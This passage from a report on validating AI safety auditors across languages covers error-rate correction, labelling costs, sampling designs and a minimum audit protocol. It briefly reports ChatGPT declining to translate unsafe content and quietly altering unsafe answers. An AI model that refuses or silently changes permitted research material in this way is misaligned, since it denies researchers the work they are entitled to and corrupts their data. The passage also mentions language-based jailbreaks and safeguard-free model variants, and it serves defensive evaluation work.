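Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here is an invented example with 10,000 replies in each of two languages:

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.99 |
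| Harmful replies flagged | 450 | 500 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 190 | 90 |
| Observed rate | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Corrected rate | 5% | 10% |

The second language has twice as much harm but looks slightly safer. For English, the correction is (0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.044 / 0.88, or 5%. For the second language, it is 0.049 / 0.49, or 10%. Correcting the second language's rate with the English error rates would give 4.4%, so it would still look safer.

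When harm is rare, the correction depends heavily on specificity. If the developer's estimate of sensitivity in the second language is off by five points in either direction, the corrected rate falls between 9.1% and 11.1%. An error of just one point in specificity gives a wider range, 8.1% to 11.8%, because nine-tenths of the replies are harmless and even a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them.

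The formula fails when an auditor flags harmful and harmless replies equally often, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. When the sum is just above 1, small errors in either figure produce very inaccurate estimates, some of them negative.

A judge's error rates measured on one model's replies may also be wrong for another model's. In the Japanese part of the joint exercise, the judge caught about half of one model's unacceptable replies and 40% of the other's, with no false alarms. It flagged 3% of the second model's replies as unacceptable. Dividing that by the share it caught for the first model would give about 6%, which is closer to the annotators' figure of 7.5% but still too low.

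### What the labels would cost

To measure sensitivity, people have to label enough harmful replies. The number needed for a 95% chance of landing within a margin m of the true value is roughly:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / m²

Here s is the expected sensitivity. For a sensitivity near 0.8 and a margin of five points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. But nobody knows in advance which replies are harmful, so annotators reading a random sample would have to go through many more:

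| Margin | Harmful replies needed | Random replies if 10% are harmful | If 5% are harmful | If 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 620 | 1,240 | 6,200 |
| 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 4,920 | 24,600 |
| 3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 13,660 | 68,300 |

An audit of ten languages and five behaviours has 50 combinations. With a five-point margin, it needs 12,300 harmful replies. If 5% of replies in each combination are harmful, finding that many means reading 246,000 random replies. Three annotators per reply would produce 738,000 labels, which would take 24,600 hours at two minutes each. Mustafa and Wu report that the professionals who adapted RTP-LX for 28 languages earned between $19 and $54 an hour. At those rates, the labels would cost between about $470,000 and $1.3 million. They would cost less if annotators could check each reply for several behaviours at once, but lying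 and help with crime usually need different prompts.

A random sample this large would also make the auditor almost unnecessary for that one audit, because labels on 4,920 random replies are enough to measure a harm rate of 5% directly, to within 0.6 points. Validating an auditor is worth the expense when the developer reuses it on millions of replies or on later models, and only for as long as its error rates stay the same.

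### Choosing which replies to label

Annotators can find harmful replies faster with enriched sampling, in which they label a larger share of the replies that are likely to be harmful and the analyst then weights each label to correct for the imbalance. The auditor's own flags can help identify likely harmful replies, but sensitivity also depends on the harmful replies the auditor missed, which a second auditor of a different kind can help find.

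Take the second language in the example, where the auditor flags 590 of 10,000 replies. Suppose a second auditor flags another 900, of which 400 are harmful:

| Replies | Total | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the auditor | 590 | 295 | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| Flagged only by the second auditor | 900 | 450 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Flagged by neither | 8,510 | 851 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

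Each reply's weight is the number of replies in its group divided by the number labelled. If one in ten replies from the last group is labelled, each harmful reply found there counts as ten. The weighted total is 1,000 harmful replies, of which the auditor flagged 500, so its sensitivity is 50%. Without weights, the estimated share of replies that are harmful would be 29% instead of 10%, and the estimated share of harmless replies that the auditor flags would be 4% instead of 1%.

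This sample of 1,596 replies measures sensitivity to within about four points. A random sample would need roughly 6,300 replies to do as well.

Leaving out the last group, which contributes only ten harmful replies, would raise the estimated sensitivity to 56% because it would ignore everything that both auditors missed. The error could be much larger in practice, since auditors trained on similar English data may miss the same things. A single wrong label in this group also changes the estimated number of harmful replies by ten, so these labels are worth checking again.

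A developer could also produce harmful replies on purpose. During development, Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and one of these could supply hundreds of harmful replies in Amharic. The replies would be quick to collect but might be too easy to recognise. When a model with safeguards does produce harmful content, it often gives a warning first, and judges tend to accept such replies. A test that used only openly harmful text would therefore overestimate the judges' sensitivity.

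Even a large project may not collect enough examples in some languages. According to Mustafa and Wu, more than 20 institutions worked on AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset. It has about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, but fewer than 200 hateful examples in some of them.

### Translating everything or sampling language families

Translating every reply into English would let a developer use one auditor with one threshold. The developer would still need labels in each language, because translation errors would add to the auditor's own. Suppose an English auditor catches 90% of harmful replies and translation preserves the harm in 90% of cases. Together they catch about 81%, far more than the 50% in the second language above. If translation preserves the harm in only half of cases, they catch 45%, and the developer would do better to judge the original replies. Only native speakers' labels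 on the originals can show which rate is closer to the truth.

Translation quality varies enough for either result to be plausible. Mustafa and Wu describe LinguaSafe, a project that combined machine translation with rewriting by a language model and corrections by people. Its error rate fell from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. Those figures are for test material translated from English, and an audit that needed people to correct every reply would lose much of the saving. The paper on another benchmark, SafetyBench, reports that ChatGPT declined to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers. For replies about weapons, the Frontier Model Forum warns that outside translation services are another place where dangerous details could leak.

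Another way to save money is to test one or two languages from each family and assume the rest behave similarly. This would improve on current coverage, which includes hardly any Dravidian languages. But family is a poor guide to how well an auditor works. Arabic and Amharic are both Semitic languages, yet Balani and Panda's English-trained probe handled hard negatives well in Arabic and did little better than guessing in Amharic. Script, the amount of training text and how a model splits words may all matter more than family.

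Sampling languages at random wouldn't justify much confidence about the rest either. An auditor that worked in ten out of ten randomly chosen languages could still plausibly fail in a quarter of the others. Sampling by language family is better suited to choosing which languages to test next. A failure in Telugu would be a good reason to test the related languages Tamil and Kannada, but a success wouldn't be a good reason to skip them.

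### A minimum protocol

The Frontier Model Forum suggests three levels of coverage, because no developer can test every language in full. It would choose the top group by number of speakers, presence of people likely to cause harm, language family, script and available resources. The Forum doesn't attach sample sizes to its levels, but the arithmetic above suggests some:

| Languages | Labels for each behaviour | What the developer could report |
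|---|---|---|
| Heavy use or high risk | about 250 harmful replies, plus harmless ones | a corrected rate, with sensitivity known to within 5 points |
| Moderate use | about 60 harmful replies, plus harmless ones | a rougher corrected rate, with sensitivity known to within 10 points |
| Little use | 300 random replies | whether harm is common, with no claim about the auditor |

If native speakers read 300 random replies and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful replies is probably below 1%. An audit shouldn't choose its language groups by usage alone, because attackers can pick a language for its weak safeguards. The Forum recommends testing more languages for jailbreaks than for ordinary use.

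An auditor may need several validations even for the users of one platform. Mustafa and Wu cite a test built for Singapore, *Lost in Localization*, in which WildGuard had an F1 of 78.9 on Singlish and 2.3 on Tamil.

A full audit in any language should test the model on prompts written by native speakers as well as translated ones. Translated prompts let researchers compare the same content across languages, while native speakers' prompts can reveal harms that no English test contains. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, has seven local categories, including regional separatism, that are missing from the lists used by MLCommons and Llama Guard. In its tests, models also gave unsafe replies more often in colloquial Indonesian than in formal Indonesian. Prompts by native speakers aren't necessarily a representative sample, however. AraSafe collected prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight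 countries, but about two-thirds of them came from Egypt.

Each language also needs hard negatives, and native speakers should write some of these too. Safety benchmarks rarely combine native data with hard negatives. Of the 37 that Mustafa and Wu scored, seven got full marks for native data and five for measuring mistakes on harmless material, but none got both. These scores are approximate. When a second reviewer rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two reviewers agreed only 51% of the time, and they later made some of the definitions more precise.

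Mixed-language replies and replies in Latin letters should have their own scores wherever people write that way. By Mustafa and Wu's count, 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks make no allowance for dialect or mixing. An audit needs harmless mixed-language prompts as much as harmful ones. In the work behind the CSRT benchmark, researchers tested filters that block text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks look unusual. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language ones, but would have looked excellent in a test with only harmful prompts.

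At least three native speakers should label each reply without seeing the auditor's verdict. Some of them should be bilingual so that researchers can compare standards between languages. For replies about weapons or hacking, the Frontier Model Forum recommends graders who know the subject as well as the language. Such people are scarce, and export controls may restrict who can read the material.

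Good labelling can matter more than how much data a language has. In a hate-speech competition that Mustafa and Wu describe, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English (0.85 against 0.81). The Bodo annotators also agreed more (a kappa of 0.63 against 0.37). The Bodo examples were easier on average, which may explain part of the difference.

Before labelling starts, the developer should write rules for how annotators label gibberish, replies in the wrong language, indirect refusals and warnings followed by harmful help. Annotators should also mark these cases separately, so that readers who prefer different rules can recalculate the rates. The developer should also specify in the rules which country's law applies.

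The developer should then set the auditor's threshold separately for each language, using one set of labelled replies, and measure sensitivity and specificity on another. A few examples can improve a threshold, as Aziz and colleagues found with probes, but they are too few to measure its error rates. Even 100 harmless replies are too few to verify a false-positive rate of 1%, because at that rate only one of them would be expected to be flagged. If the auditor is a judge with no threshold, the developer should test any revised rubric on fresh replies.

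An audit needs to report results for each language separately, with the uncorrected rate, the corrected rate and its margin of error. An average can hide a low score in one language even when every label is right. Yong and colleagues reanalysed harmlessness scores from an earlier study of ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but scored lower in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). Another model, Vicuna, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

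They recommend reporting the result for the worst language alongside the average. That result is only as reliable as the auditor, and the lowest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too low. The developer should therefore label more replies in that language before drawing conclusions from the result.

The report should also list the languages the model can write in but the audit left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and an untested language is one such setting. The list should include any language in which the developer ran an auditor that nobody had validated for that language, because readers may otherwise trust the published rate.
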